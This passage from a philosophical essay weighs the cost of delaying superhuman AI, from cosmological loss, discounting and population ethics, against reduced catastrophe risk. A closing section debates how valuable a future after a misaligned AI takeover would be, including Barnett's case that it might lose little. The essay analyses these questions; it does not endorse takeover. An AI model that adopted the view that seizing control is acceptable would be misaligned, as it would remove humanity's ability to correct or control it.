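Delay could lose more of the reachable universe if other civilisations take galaxies first. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain why humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early. If the evolution of a technological species requires several very unlikely steps, perhaps six, the chance of completing them all rises steeply with the time available. Most such species should then appear far in the future, on planets of long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues propose that "loud" civilisations impose a deadline. These civilisations spread quickly, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent newcomers from arising inside it, so any species that finds an empty sky must have come early.

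"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" models "loud" civilisations, which expand and visibly change the space they control. The paper fits this model to the history of life on Earth, the date of humanity's appearance and the absence of visible aliens. It estimates that loud civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

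Hanson and colleagues do not calculate δ, but a rough value follows from their dates. Suppose two civilisations expand towards each other at the same speed and meet after $M$ years. If one of them starts a year later, the meeting point moves towards it by half a year's travel. Its territory has a radius of $M$ years' travel, so with rivals on all sides it loses a fraction

$$\delta \approx \frac{3 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{M} = \frac{1.5}{M}.$$

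This gives $7.5 \times 10^{-10}$ for a meeting in 2 billion years and $7.5 \times 10^{-9}$ for one in 200 million years. The higher figure is about 40 times the value without rivals.

On an impersonal view, the lives of aliens count too. If aliens used their galaxies half as well as humanity's descendants would, each galaxy lost to them would keep half its value. Losing humanity's entire future would also be half as bad, because aliens would eventually take those galaxies too. The yearly loss would therefore be about the same fraction of what is at stake.

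The evidence for rivals is thin because it depends on treating the date when one species, ours, appeared as typical. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached Earth from more than 2.5 million galaxies. Nobody has seen any such probes, which suggests that nearby rivals are rare. But *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that expanding civilisations are easy to see, and argues that machines might spread without harvesting energy on the scale of whole galaxies. Hanson and colleagues similarly allow for aliens that change their surroundings only subtly and expand more slowly. If expansion is hard to see, an empty sky is weaker evidence of how soon we might meet rivals.

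### Is dark energy weakening?

All the figures for lost galaxies assume that dark energy stays constant, which means that $w$, its pressure divided by its energy density, equals −1. According to Ord, the results would be roughly similar if $w$ were between −1 and −1/3, because expansion would keep accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies would be within reach. If $w$ were above −1/3, a traveller could in principle reach any galaxy. If $w$ stayed below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms in what cosmologists call the Big Rip.

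In 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, or DESI, reported signs that dark energy is changing. DESI measures a characteristic spacing between galaxies that dates from the early universe and serves as a ruler for later expansion. Its second data release drew on more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. As *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) reports, combining these measurements with the background radiation favoured changing dark energy at 3.1σ. Adding supernovae, which astronomers use to measure distance, gave between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on the catalogue. (The σ figure measures how surprising the data would be if dark energy were constant. At 3σ the odds of a discrepancy that large by chance are about 1 in 370, and physicists usually want 5σ before they claim a discovery.)

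The strongest of these results fell from 4.2σ to 3.2σ after the Dark Energy Survey recalibrated its supernovae, according to *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026). Reanalyses of the other two catalogues now give 3.2σ and 3.4σ. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO*, tried five formulas for how $w$ might change and found between 2.1σ and 3.7σ. Turyshev (2026), in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, warns that the preference is particularly sensitive to small errors in measured supernova brightness. New work, including *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (2026), still relies on the same DESI release. The evidence for changing dark energy is therefore still inconclusive, and somewhat weaker than it looked in 2025.

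The fits of Wang and colleagues favour a $w$ that was below −1 in the past and is above −1 today. If that trend continued, acceleration would slow, more galaxies would stay within reach and δ would fall. If dark energy faded away completely, no galaxy would ever become unreachable, and delay would lose only fuel and whatever rivals took. But the fits are based on past expansion and may not hold for the next hundred billion years. If dark energy grew stronger instead, δ would not rise by much. Even if a Big Rip came in only 20 billion years, a year's delay would probably lose no more than a few parts in ten billion.

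### If large-scale settlement is impossible

Travel between galaxies may be impossible, perhaps because no machine can keep working through millions of years in empty space. In that case, a civilisation could settle only the Milky Way and would lose nothing as other galaxies recede. Its δ would come only from stars using up their fuel, and would be $10^{-10}$ or less.

If nobody can live beyond Earth, delay uses up some of the planet's limited habitable time. Hanson and colleagues use an estimate that Earth will stay habitable for complex life for another 1.1 billion years. If every year after superhuman AI safely arrives is equally good, and the years spent waiting are worth nothing by comparison, each year of delay loses $1/(1.1 \times 10^9)$, or about $9 \times 10^{-10}$, of the future's potential value. This is an overestimate, since people can live good lives while they wait.

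A year of delay loses far less than a catastrophe would, whether or not a civilisation settles space. A civilisation confined to Earth loses about five times as large a share of its future per year as one that could reach the whole affectable universe, but that share is still less than a billionth. Its future would also hold vastly fewer lives, and would weigh much less against the interests of people alive today.

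### What would repay a ten-year delay

The table below applies the break-even rule to a ten-year delay when the risk without the delay is 20%. The required fall in risk, Δp, is then about eight times δ. A Δp of $10^{-8}$ is a millionth of a percentage point.

| Assumption | δ, loss per year | Δp that repays ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies move out of reach; fuel loss negligible | $1.8 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-9}$ |
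| Galaxies move out of reach; starlight is the only fuel | $2.8 \times 10^{-10}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| No loss from expansion; starlight is the only fuel | $10^{-10}$ | $8 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| No loss from expansion; black holes release 5.7% of stellar mass | $1.2 \times 10^{-12}$ | $10^{-11}$ |
| One connected civilisation computes in a colder universe | at most $6.8 \times 10^{-14}$ | at most $5.4 \times 10^{-13}$ |
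| Rivals arrive in 2 billion years | $7.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | $6 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Rivals arrive in 200 million years | $7.5 \times 10^{-9}$ | $6 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Life stays on Earth for 1.1 billion years | $9 \times 10^{-10}$ | $7 \times 10^{-9}$ |

The table's estimates of δ differ by a factor of about 100,000, but even the highest would have to be some 160,000 times higher before a ten-year delay needed to lower the risk by a full percentage point to be justified. If the future has a fixed end date, the delay would need to lower the risk by that much only if the future lasted about 800 years.

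## How long the future lasts and how its value is counted

Every estimate of δ so far treats a good year as worth the same whenever it comes. Without that assumption, delay can matter much more. If well-being next year counts for 1% less than well-being this year, δ is about 0.01, more than a million times the highest cosmological estimate. Other doubts about the long future, such as whether it will stay dangerous or whether extra lives add much value, mostly reduce what is at stake without making delay worse relative to risk.

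### Discounting future well-being

Economists often discount future benefits by several percent a year, partly because money loses value and things wear out. Those reasons have nothing to do with how much future people matter. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, gives two others: a future benefit may never arrive, and, on a view called pure time preference, benefits matter less simply because they come later.

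If pure time preference has a constant rate $\rho$, waiting $T$ years divides the value of everything after the transition by $(1+\rho)^T$. Waiting is then better when

$$\frac{1-p+\Delta p}{1-p} > (1+\rho)^T.$$

The size and shape of the future cancel out, as long as the delay postpones all of it by $T$ years. The table gives the longest delay worth accepting to reduce risk by one point. Its last column shows how many deaths a thousand years from now would count as much as one death today.

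| Discount rate | Risk falls from 1% to 0% | Risk falls from 20% to 19% | Deaths in 1,000 years equal to one today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4 months | 5 months | 7 trillion |
| 1% | 1 year | 1.2 years | 21,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 12 years | 2.7 |
| 0.01% | 100 years | 124 years | 1.1 |

Without discounting, the same fall in risk was worth a delay of at least 10 million years. At a 1% discount rate, a ten-year cap would have to cut a 20% risk to about 11.6% to be worthwhile, which is demanding but perhaps achievable. No delay longer than 22 years could be worthwhile, even if it removed the risk completely.

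A 1% rate also gives almost no weight to most of the universe. Suppose settlers spread in all directions at a steady speed, so that the value of each year grows with the cube of the time since they set out. After discounting, the most valuable year comes about 300 years after departure. Even at the speed of light, they would have travelled only about 300 light years by then, in a galaxy roughly 100,000 light years across.

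The main argument against pure time preference is that when a person suffers doesn't seem to affect how bad the suffering is. If it were right to discount at 1% a year, an official a thousand years ago would have been right to let 20,000 people living today die to save one of his contemporaries. Thorstad reports that many philosophers find pure time preference hard to justify for this kind of reason. Ord adds, in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), that if faster progress is good only because of pure time preference, the case for it is "fundamentally about robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

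One argument for discounting is that morality would be too demanding without it. If the far future counts in full, people alive today could be obliged to give up nearly everything for tiny improvements to it. But this seems to be a reason to limit how much people can be obliged to give up, and it doesn't show that later suffering is less bad.

Another argument for discounting is that infinite totals are hard to compare. For this reason, Bostrom concedes in a footnote that utilitarians may have to compromise on discounting if their actions could affect infinitely many people. But any constant positive rate would keep the total finite as long as the value of each year didn't grow exponentially, so the argument supports a rate of one in a trillion a year just as well as 1%.

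Partiality is probably a better defence of discounting. Most people think it's acceptable to care more about their own children and grandchildren than about strangers, and the people of the distant future are strangers. But someone born in 10,000 years is hardly less of a stranger than someone born in 10,010 years, so partiality supports a weight that falls for a few centuries and then levels off. Suppose it levels off at a thousandth of the weight of people today. A billion-year future is then worth about as much as a million years at full weight, and a ten-year delay loses about one part in 100,000 of that value. Reducing risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would make up for the loss. Bostrom's conclusion would fail only if the discount rate stayed near 1% for many centuries, which partiality doesn't support.

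### Danger that continues after the transition

Uncertainty is a less controversial reason to discount, since nobody benefits from a future that humanity doesn't live to see. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) uses this reason to argue that people who think existential risk is high should care less about reducing it. He extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

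In the simplest version, every century has the same value $C$ and the same probability $k$ of extinction. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

$$C\left[1 + (1-k) + (1-k)^2 + \dots\right] = \frac{C}{k}.$$

Thorstad uses 20% as a typical pessimistic value of $k$. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the median estimate at a 2008 conference in Oxford put the risk of human extinction by then at 19%. If the risk is 20% in every century, surviving this century is worth only five centuries, so lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth five years of civilisation. If the risk were 0.1% in every century, it could not fall by a full point, but lowering this century's risk by a hundredth of a point would be worth ten years.

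Halving this century's risk is worth half of one century's value whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%, because at 2% the reduction is smaller but protects a longer future. Removing this century's risk completely is worth exactly one century's value. Even cutting the risk by a tenth in this and every later century would be worth only five-ninths of a century's value if the risk started at 20%.

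Growth raises these figures much more for optimists than for pessimists. If the value of each century grows with the cube of time, as it might during steady expansion into space, a 10% proportional cut in this century's risk is worth about 60 centuries when $k$ is 20% and about 73,500 when $k$ is 2%.

None of this changes how much delay a given reduction in risk justifies. Let $W$ be the expected value of the future once superhuman AI has arrived safely, with all later dangers included. Building it now is worth $(1-p)W$. Building it after a delay is worth $(1-p+\Delta p)W$, apart from dangers during the wait and the small losses from cosmology. $W$ cancels when the two are compared, however small later dangers make it. A danger that begins with the transition reduces value according to the time since the transition, so delay postpones the danger without increasing the reduction. Discounting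 is different because it reduces value according to the date, and a later start therefore means a larger reduction.

In Thorstad's earlier example, with a risk of 1% a century, a ten-year delay lost a thousandth of the future's value. This is correct only if the risk is already present during the delay, and so is part of the background risk h, or if civilisation has a fixed span of 10,000 years and the delay uses up ten of them.

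### The time of perils

Pessimists can reply that existential risk will be high for a few centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. The table shows his results, in centuries of civilisation, for a 10% proportional cut in this century's risk from a starting level of 20%.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 50 |
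|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

(The paper's text gives 160 centuries for two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%, but its formula and table both give 16.)

Thorstad illustrates why the length of the dangerous period matters with the example of a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long, happy life follows, the person should spend heavily on surviving. If it lasts a year, death is nearly certain whatever the person does, and it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

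Thorstad considers three reasons to expect a short dangerous period and finds none sufficient. The first is that humanity may grow wiser, for example by acting as a single community instead of as separate nations. But a country with 5% of the world's population would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent a global catastrophe if it acted for everyone, and Thorstad thinks pessimists need a much larger change. The second is that richer societies will spend more on safety. They do in Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, but the danger in that model comes from consumption, while most pessimists worry about new technology. The third is that people will settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in ten thousand this century, and a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop an AI that had taken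 over the Earth.

These criticisms leave out the possibility most relevant to superhuman AI, which is that AI could itself end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority that manages existential risks. Thorstad says in a footnote that he will not discuss this. If superhuman AI arrived safely and could suppress engineered plagues and nuclear war, the dangerous period might end within decades. But superhuman AI might also create new dangers that nobody has thought of.

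Even for a pessimist, a modest probability that the danger will end makes reducing risk now much more valuable. Suppose someone thinks existential risk is 20% in this century and the next, with a 1% chance that it then falls to 0.01% per century and a 99% chance that it stays at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as if the danger were certain to last. Thorstad's argument therefore greatly reduces the stakes only for someone almost sure that existential risk will stay high.

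### How long a difference lasts

*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) examines a related doubt about longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the very distant future. The doubt is that preventing an extinction may eventually stop making a difference, because another catastrophe could destroy the survivors or another civilisation could fill the space that humanity would have left empty.

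Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on vitamin A supplements would save about 333 lives, while spending it on preventing extinction would lower the risk of extinction over the next thousand years by a deliberately cautious $2 \times 10^{-14}$. He gets this figure by supposing that all human labour over that time could lower the risk by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of that labour.

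If civilisation later spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, preventing extinction does more good as long as the yearly probability of an event that cancels the difference is below about 0.0135%, or about 1.3% a century. A constant risk of 20% a century would be about 16 times too high. Tarsney calls his conclusions mixed, partly because the result can depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

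He also sets aside attempts to bring the future forward, so his model doesn't measure the loss from delay. But it helps to show why lowering the stakes doesn't in itself favour speed. If cancelling events are common, a charity may do better to buy vitamin A than to work on existential risk, but an insecure future is no more a reason to build superhuman AI sooner than to build it later.

### Whether the end moves too

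If civilisation will end on a fixed date, every year of delay shortens the future by a year, but the end may instead depend on what civilisation does. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord treats the value of the future as the area under a curve that shows how well things are going at each time. He calls shifting the curve to an earlier date an advancement. A delay shifts it to a later date.

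Ord's essay for Forethought examines the effect of a one-year advancement when the quality of life is rising. If the end date is fixed, people skip a year at today's quality and gain a year at the final quality, which could be much higher. If the end also comes a year sooner, they skip the year at today's quality and gain nothing in exchange. Slowing down would then add a year of present-day life at no loss. On that assumption, δ is zero or even slightly negative.

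Ord's examples of fixed ends are the Sun burning out, an asteroid impact and a supervolcano eruption. The end might move with progress if civilisation declined because of its bureaucracy, used up its resources too early or destroyed itself in a nuclear war. He doesn't say which kind of end is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing that progress is bad. He objects that a familiar argument for progress depends on whether progress also moves the end, a question that economists and historians rarely ask.

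Even someone who thinks a moving end is much more likely should not set δ to zero. Suppose there is a 90% chance that civilisation ends 10,000 years after the transition, whenever that happens, and a 10% chance that it lasts until a fixed date a billion years away. Nearly all of the expected value lies in the long future, so a year of delay still reduces the expected value by about a billionth.

A cap on AI would also delay only some things. Ord considers shifting all of civilisation's progress earlier or later together, and treats advancing some kinds relative to others as a different kind of intervention. Alignment research would continue during a cap, which is the purpose of having one, but so would the use of scarce resources and the growth of bureaucracy. The end might then be postponed by less than the length of the cap, and δ would lie between zero and its value for a fixed end.

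### Resources that add less and less

Twice the resources can support twice as many people, so on the total view a civilisation's value grows in proportion to the resources it controls, even though each person gains less and less from getting richer. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money, but he thinks advanced technology might provide new ways to turn resources into well-being, such as longer lives and greater mental powers.

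The future's total value may still grow more slowly than its resources, perhaps because later lives repeat what earlier ones achieved. Suppose it grows with the square root of the number of galaxies. Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies are then worth about 140,000 times as much as one galaxy. Losing a small percentage of the galaxies reduces the value by only about half that percentage, so δ falls from $1.8 \times 10^{-10}$ to $0.9 \times 10^{-10}$. If one galaxy is enough for everything worth having, losing the others doesn't reduce the value. In each case, a catastrophe on Earth before anyone leaves would still destroy the whole future.

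A delay would lose more value if value grew faster than resources. But value would have to grow with roughly the seven-millionth power of the number of galaxies before a ten-year delay had to cut a 20% risk to 19% to be worthwhile, and no serious theory of value implies anything like that.

### A future on Earth alone

If nobody ever settles space, the limit on Earth's habitable time implies a δ of about $9 \times 10^{-10}$. The stakes fall much further than this small rise in δ suggests. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, use $10^{17}$ future people as a fairly conservative figure for an Earthbound future, based on ten billion people per century for a billion years. For a future among the stars, they quote Bostrom's estimate of at least $10^{32}$ century-long lives, a million billion times as many.

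For lives on Earth alone, a one-percentage-point fall in risk is worth $10^{15}$ lives, while a ten-year delay loses at most about $10^9$. The fall in risk is still a million times more important.

If the risk of extinction persists, much less may be at stake. With ten billion lives per century and a 20% risk of extinction in every century, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth about 500 million lives, roughly the number of people who now die in eight years. Tarsney's comparison also changes. If $1 million lowers the risk by only $2 \times 10^{-14}$, a population of ten billion would have to last about 50 million years before spending the money on preventing extinction did more good than spending it on vitamin A. Someone who expects humanity to stay on Earth and remain in danger therefore has much less reason to let the far future outweigh the interests of people alive today,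 though this does not strengthen the impersonal case for haste.

### Average and critical-level views

The critical-level view is an alternative to the total view for valuing large populations impersonally. On this view, a new life with well-being $w$ adds $w - c$ to the value of the world, so it makes the world better only if $w$ exceeds the critical level $c$. A positive critical level avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because adding lives barely worth living then makes the world worse.

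Subtracting the critical level $c$ from the well-being of every future life reduces the losses from delay and from catastrophe by the same proportion, if average well-being is the same at all times. The exchange rate between the two losses therefore does not change, as long as average well-being is above $c$. If it is below $c$, a larger future is worse, and the argument for protecting it fails.

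On the average view, a population is better if its average well-being is higher, however many people it contains. A huge, happy future population raises the average to roughly its own level, so making that population slightly smaller has almost no effect on the average. If ten billion people are alive today, $10^{17}$ are to come, and nobody else exists, losing 1% of the future population loses only about a ten-millionth of 1% of the gain in average well-being. Delay therefore matters even less relative to catastrophe than it does on the total view.

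But the gain itself may be small. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, avoiding a catastrophe allows $10^{17}$ people to exist with a well-being of 2. The alternative is to raise the well-being of the ten billion people alive now from 1 to 1.5. On the average view, if nobody else has ever existed, avoiding the catastrophe is only about twice as good as helping the living. On a critical-level view with $c$ set to zero, it is 40 million times as good.

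Tarsney and Thomas point out that many other creatures have existed, and that their number greatly affects the average view. If $n$ creatures already exist, with average well-being $a$, adding one whose well-being is $w$ changes the average by

$$\frac{w-a}{n+1}.$$

When $n$ is enormous, each further addition changes the average by almost the same amount, so the combined effect of several additions is close to the sum of their separate effects. The average view then agrees closely with a critical-level view with critical level $a$. The two philosophers prove similar results for views on which extra lives add less and less value, and for several that penalise inequality.

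The table shows how much better it is to avoid the catastrophe than to help the living, assuming a background population with an average well-being of zero exists either way.

| Background population | Average view |
|---|---|
| None | 2 times as good |
| $10^{13}$ | 4,000 times as good |
| $10^{20}$ | 40 million times as good |

The $10^{13}$ figure comes from wild mammals. If 100 billion mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out, and each lived about ten years, there have been about $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ in total. Weighting each by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons relative to a human's, with mice representing all mammals, gives the equivalent of about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ humans. The largest background in the table would require about 1,000 alien civilisations, each as populous as a future humanity on Earth.

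Someone who leaves out both animals and aliens gets a much weaker result. About $10^{11}$ humans have ever lived. If those humans make up the whole background and their average well-being was zero, avoiding the catastrophe is about 42 times as good as helping the living, which is still a strong reason to avoid it but not an astronomical one.

A defender of the average view could instead average only over lives that present choices can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that two people with the same values and information might then work against each other only because they act at different times. They add that most choices barely change the number of wild animals in the coming century, so perhaps $10^{13}$ mammals would still belong to the background population.

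The well-being of the background population matters as much as its size. Small animals with short lives probably have an average well-being close to zero or slightly below it, which would bring the average view close to the total view. But if most creatures in the universe belong to advanced civilisations and have much better lives than humans ever will, adding many merely good human lives would lower the average. Losing those lives would then make the universe better on the average view.

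## What a takeover by misaligned AI would lose

Bostrom's 2003 argument compares a civilisation that expands with one that never does. That comparison fits an asteroid that kills all life on Earth better than it fits an AI takeover, because a misaligned AI could kill or displace humanity and then settle the galaxies itself. Even if humans went extinct, the future's value would be lost only if nothing the AI did with the universe was worth much.

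William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that an AI that killed or disempowered everyone would probably go on to build a growing civilisation. On this view, anyone who thinks a takeover is bad in the long run must think that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill suspects that most readers think it would be.

Even human extinction without AI might not leave our part of space empty. If most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If no species did, he gives aliens about an even chance of settling the region. If those replacements would be as good as humanity's descendants, preventing human extinction is worth only about a quarter of what it seems.

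### The gain from preventing a takeover

The break-even rule has so far assumed that u, the value of a misaligned AI's future as a fraction of a good human-guided one, is zero. To drop that assumption, count a good human-guided future as 1 and let p be the probability of a takeover. The expected value of building superhuman AI now is

$$(1-p) + pu = 1 - p(1-u).$$

A delay that lowers p by Δp therefore adds Δp(1 − u). It also postpones whatever future follows, whoever runs it, so waiting $T$ years is better when

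$$\frac{\Delta p\,(1-u)}{1-(p-\Delta p)(1-u)} > \delta T.$$

The table gives the longest delay worth accepting to cut the risk of takeover from 20% to 19%, with δ set to one billionth.

| Takeover value, u | Gain, as a share of a good future | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 12 million years |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 5.5 million years |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 1 million years |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 100,000 years |
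| 0.999999 | 0.000001% | 10 years |

Even if the AI's future would be 90% as good as ours, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth about a million years of delay. With the cosmological estimate of δ, $1.8 \times 10^{-10}$, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile for the same reduction unless u were within about two ten-millionths of 1.

If waiting carries other dangers, a much lower u is enough to cancel the benefit of waiting. A nuclear war or plague that ended civilisation during the wait would prevent the AI's future as well as the human one, so a high u doesn't make that loss smaller. At the earlier background risk of 0.01% a year, a ten-year wait loses about 0.1% of the future's expected value. That is about a tenth of the gain from a one-percentage-point fall in takeover risk if u is 0, and about all of it if u is 0.9.

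### Why u might be high

Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) that, on the total view, a takeover might lose little or nothing in the long run. AIs that took over would presumably get much of what they wanted, and their well-being would count too, so giving them human preferences would not obviously increase total well-being. Alignment would increase it if future beings became more likely to be conscious or to want to create others with good lives, but Barnett finds only weak reasons to expect either.

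Many people think octopuses and humans are both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Barnett argues that if consciousness evolved separately in such different brains, it is probably not rare, and sufficiently complex AIs may well have it whether or not they are aligned. An AI could also have a pointless goal and still enjoy pursuing it. Barnett sees no great moral difference between a person wanting a luxury watch and an AI wanting to make a paperclip, if getting what they want satisfies them both.

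Developers train AIs largely on human writing, so even misaligned AIs would probably pick up human ideas about what is valuable. Human values also fit the total view poorly. Few people are total utilitarians, and apart from having children, people mostly create conscious creatures to use them, as when they raise animals for meat. Many would rather preserve wild land than cover it with computers that run vast numbers of happy minds. An AI without that attachment to nature might produce more well-being than people would.

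Barnett concludes that alignment is plausibly about neutral on the total view, which amounts to putting u near 1. He still thinks it would be terrible if everyone died, and he supports alignment work for the sake of people alive now. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he compares giving misaligned AIs some control of the future to giving it to human children, who may not share all their parents' values either.

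### Why u might be close to zero

Christiano thinks comparing AIs to corporations is just as accurate as comparing them to children. In a passage Barnett quotes, Christiano imagines an "automated PepsiCo spreading throughout the universe" in pursuit of something like profit. Such a system could be extremely capable without enjoying anything.

One reader, in the comments on Barnett's essay, suggested why the example of the octopus persuades so few people who expect disaster. They tend to think of intelligence as a bare ability to achieve goals, and of consciousness, joy and friendship as things that humans happen to value. Evolution may have produced both in the same animals, but that doesn't show that the first needs the second. (The reader doubted this picture of intelligence.)

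Another reader, who works on AI safety, objected to Barnett that a computer devoted to running good lives could hold far more well-being than the same computer running AI workers, even if the workers were conscious. Most of the value in any future would therefore come from whoever deliberately tried to create it, even if they controlled only a small share of the resources. This reader expected thoughtful humans to increasingly agree on what is worth creating, and expected current training methods to give AIs strange and very specific values.

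Barnett replied that an AI that makes itself extremely happy adds as much value as an altruist who makes someone else happy. The other reader answered that selfish agents have little reason to create many more happy beings, and that current training probably produces AIs that care about outcomes in the world rather than their own experiences.

A third reader, Rohin, quantified a similar objection. Suppose a million sets of values are compatible with humanity's general moral concepts, and people today hold a thousand of them, one of which is utilitarianism. An aligned AI would give utilitarianism a weight of one in a thousand. A misaligned AI that picked its values at random from the million would give it an expected weight of one in a million. u would then be about 0.001 by a utilitarian's standards.

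Barnett answered that nobody knows the values of the next human generation either, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 or 1,000 years ago. Rohin replied that he shares much more background with future humans than with a misaligned AI. The toy model probably makes u too low, because its result depends almost entirely on the random choice. If learning from human writing gave an AI even a 10% chance of sharing human values, u would rise to about 0.1.

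How much a takeover would lose also depends on what makes a life go well. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three accounts of well-being that mostly agree today but might not in a world of designed minds. If well-being is getting what you want, AIs might have it without feeling anything. If it is having good experiences, unconscious AIs have none. If it also requires things like knowledge and friendship, even blissful AIs might lack most of what matters.

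u is probably well below 1, because a good human-guided future could include any AIs that were worth creating. According to *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, Christiano allows that a misaligned AI might be a good successor but still prefers an aligned one. A reader of Barnett's essay supported this preference by arguing that people who kept control could still let AIs with inhuman values spread through the universe if that turned out to be good, but could not regain control once they had lost it. Barnett objects that this argument favours human values arbitrarily. It also assumes that people would use the option well.

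Nobody has good evidence for a particular value of u, but the break-even rule depends only on its expected value. If a misaligned AI's future is equally likely to be worthless or as good as ours, the expected u is 0.5 and the gain from preventing a takeover is halved. If the expected u is above 1, the argument for caution reverses. For example, someone who thinks AI futures have a 90% chance of being worthless and a 10% chance of being twenty times as good as ours has an expected u of 2, and should expect preventing a takeover to make the long-run future worse. An expected u above 1 is hard to believe if the comparison is with a good human-guided future, since its inhabitants could copy whatever the AIs did so well, but it is easier to believe if the comparison is with the future people would actually produce.

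### How good a human-guided future would be

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that humanity could avoid catastrophe and still achieve only a small part of what is possible. He thinks, roughly, that we have a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that the future would then be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. By "surviving" he means avoiding a near-total loss of value, and he counts a misaligned takeover as such a loss, so he in effect sets u near zero.

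If the chance of survival is exactly 80% and surviving futures are worth exactly 10% as much as the best feasible future, removing all risk of catastrophe adds 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as the best adds 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk. MacAskill doesn't conclude that improving surviving futures should come first, because that may be much harder than preventing a catastrophe.

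The 10% looks low, and *No Easy Eutopia* defends it by describing a future that most people would call a utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all free and wonderfully happy. There is no war, and animals hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think even this future could miss most of the value that is possible, perhaps because nearly all galaxies go unused or people misunderstand what makes a life good. They treat the value of a future as the product of many factors, so modest shortfalls in several of them can combine into a large loss. With ten factors, for example, a future that scored 80% on each would be worth only about 11% of the best.

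Under Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition of value, the best future is more than twice as good as another if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and early extinction is better than getting the other for certain. If they are right about how much value most futures miss, then many futures that seem wonderful are worse, even if guaranteed, than a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction. Many people will resist this conclusion, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view is not intuitively obvious. Someone who would refuse the 60% gamble has a reason to put the share of value that survivors achieve well above 10%. A low percentage needn't mean a bleak world, as *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out, since a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best might still be pleasant to live in.

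Let $f$ be the expected value of the future if humans keep control, and measure both $f$ and u against the best feasible future. The gain from preventing takeovers is then

$$\Delta p\,(f-u).$$

If $u$ is zero, $f$ cancels out, just as the number of future lives did, so a low $f$ doesn't change how long people should wait. If $u$ is above zero, a low $f$ weakens the case for waiting, which reverses once $u$ exceeds $f$. With an $f$ of 0.1, an AI would do better than humans if it achieved just over a tenth of what is possible.

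But whatever makes the best futures hard for people to reach would probably make them hard for a misaligned AI to reach too. If good futures are a narrow target, an AI that isn't aiming at them is likely to miss. The exception is an AI that works out what is valuable and comes to care about it, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say a society run by such AIs could reach a near-best future. *Better Futures* is therefore a reason to lower both $f$ and $u$, and it doesn't clearly make haste more attractive.

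### Futures worse than nothing

Either kind of future could contain more suffering than happiness. One of Barnett's readers suggested that fear and stress might be useful in AI workers, so a misaligned AI might create enormous numbers of workers that feel them. Humans could do much the same. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the suffering in animal farming may already outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being, and people might one day treat digital minds as property. MacAskill also worries about dictators, since people who seek that much power are more likely than average to be sadists. Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds the danger of extortion. Groups with different values might gain a great deal by trading, but if some of them threatened to create what others most wanted to prevent, the threats could cancel or outweigh those gains.

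A negative u makes preventing a takeover more valuable. If an AI's future would be as bad as a good human-guided future would be good, u is −1, and cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth a delay of 32 million years instead of 12 million. If u is low enough, even a delay that does nothing for safety is worthwhile, because the expected value of expanding is negative and it is better to start later. This happens when

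$$(1-p)f + pu < 0.$$

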